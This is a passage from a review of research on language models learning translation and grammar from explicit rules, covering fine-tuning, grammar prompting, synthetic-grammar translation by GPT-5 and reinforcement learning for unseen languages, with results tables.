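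Fine-tuning raised the average score with the grammar from 9.5% to 62.9%, and from 13% to 88% on the French patterns alone. The score did not rise when the prompt had examples in place of the grammar (1.8% before fine-tuning and 1.4% after), so the model was using the explanations. But the training did not help with the Latin-based languages. Averaged over all prompts, the scores for translating their sentences into English fell from 10.3% to 1.3%.

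The skill also did not carry over from easier patterns to harder ones. The team trained the model on seven courses in order of difficulty and tested it after each. After five courses, on nouns, adjectives and verbs, it still scored 0% on phrases like *the crosses that we chose*, in which the French participle has to agree with *crosses*. The skill carried over better from harder patterns to easier ones. After training on only two of the harder groups of patterns, the model scored 92% on simple plurals. As in most of the BabyLM experiments on order, starting with easy material did not help.

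The model may have learned to use a French grammar rather than grammars in general. A cipher changes the letters of French but keeps its system of plurals, genders and participles, so all the training languages had the same underlying structure. Another result also supports this interpretation. With only a dictionary, the model translated none of the plural phrases into English correctly before fine-tuning. Afterwards it got 81% right without reasoning aloud, presumably because it had learned to expect a plural. Training on grammars of many unrelated languages would better test whether the skill can become general.

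### One rule at a time

A whole grammar book contains hundreds of rules, and the model has to find the relevant one. *Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) supplies only that rule. In its method, called grammar prompting, a large model first explains one grammatical pattern in about 250 words, without example sentences. The model under test then reads the explanation and chooses the grammatical sentence from a pair.

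One pair consists of *Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes* and *A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes*. The first is correct because *ever* has to fall within the reach of *only*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second after paraphrasing both sentences in a way that hid the difference. When given an explanation of the rule, it chose the first.

The team tested two large models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three smaller ones on English, Chinese and Russian, using patterns that were relatively hard for GPT-4o. The table gives the average lead of the large models over the small ones, in percentage points.

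| Prompt | English | Chinese | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| With a stated rule | 17.4 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| With a rule and step-by-step reasoning | 9.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

A rule helped both small and large models in every language. In English it helped the large models more, so the gap widened: small models rose from 66.0% to 73.6% and large ones from 78.9% to 91.0%. In Chinese the large models began at 90.2% and had little room to improve, so the gap was almost certain to narrow somewhat once the small models improved. The small models seem to need the reasoning steps to apply an English rule that the large ones can apply directly.

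Two controls support the claim that the content of the rule matters. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on the English test with the relevant explanation and 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated pattern. It scored only 77.8% when the prompt contained the explanations of all the patterns, like a small textbook. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to pick out the right rule itself, which may also be why whole grammar books help so little. Explanations written for beginners worked slightly better than those written for linguists.

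Given three labelled pairs of sentences instead of a rule, Sonnet scored 97.3% in English, above its best score with a rule, 95.2%. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, scored only 65.3% with the pairs, but 77.9% with a rule and step-by-step reasoning. The weaker model thus benefited more from an explicit rule, but all these models already knew English, Chinese and Russian, so a rule only had to remind them of a pattern they had seen many times.

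### Bigger grammars and newer models

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 can translate from rules alone. They generated pairs of invented languages from formal grammars in which each rule specifies how to build a phrase in both languages. A rule for English and Japanese, for example, would put the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so that *I open the box* corresponds to *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The prompt contained the rules, including the vocabulary, and one sentence to translate, with no translated examples.

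GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. This contradicts a strong reading of Aycock's results, that models cannot use a description of a language without translated sentences. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards several thousand rules, which is about the size Petty and colleagues think a human language needs. It also fell noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. GPT-5 therefore had the same limit that Marmonier's team found in GPT-4o mini, but at a higher level of difficulty. Models have improved quickly since GPT-5, so newer ones probably fail at a higher level still.

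Changing the word order made almost no difference. Translation was hardest when verbs agreed with their subjects in the target language but not in the source language. GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, copying a word without translating it, and leaving words out. Keeping track of a long list seems to be a bigger problem than following a rule. Unfamiliar spelling caused even more trouble, and GPT-5 got no sentence right when the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks.

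The failure to transfer a skill to new languages may depend on the training method. Marmonier and colleagues had suggested trying reinforcement learning and a wider range of languages. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. Their prompts contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. They trained small models on seven languages from grammar books and several varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Each model wrote several translations for each prompt, and training made those with above-average chrF scores more likely. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the correct translations.

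The table gives chrF scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The five new languages are Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin.

| Training | Romansh varieties seen in training | Five new languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on correct translations | 60 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Fine-tuning produced the best scores on familiar languages but halved the score on new ones, much as Marmonier's fine-tuning had hurt translation from the Latin-based languages. Reinforcement learning raised scores on both. A score of 27 still indicates a poor translation, and the gain may have little to do with grammar. Every prompt also contained dictionary entries and translated sentences, so the model may have just become better at looking up words. Šnajdr and colleagues could test this by training one model with the grammar passages and another without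 them.
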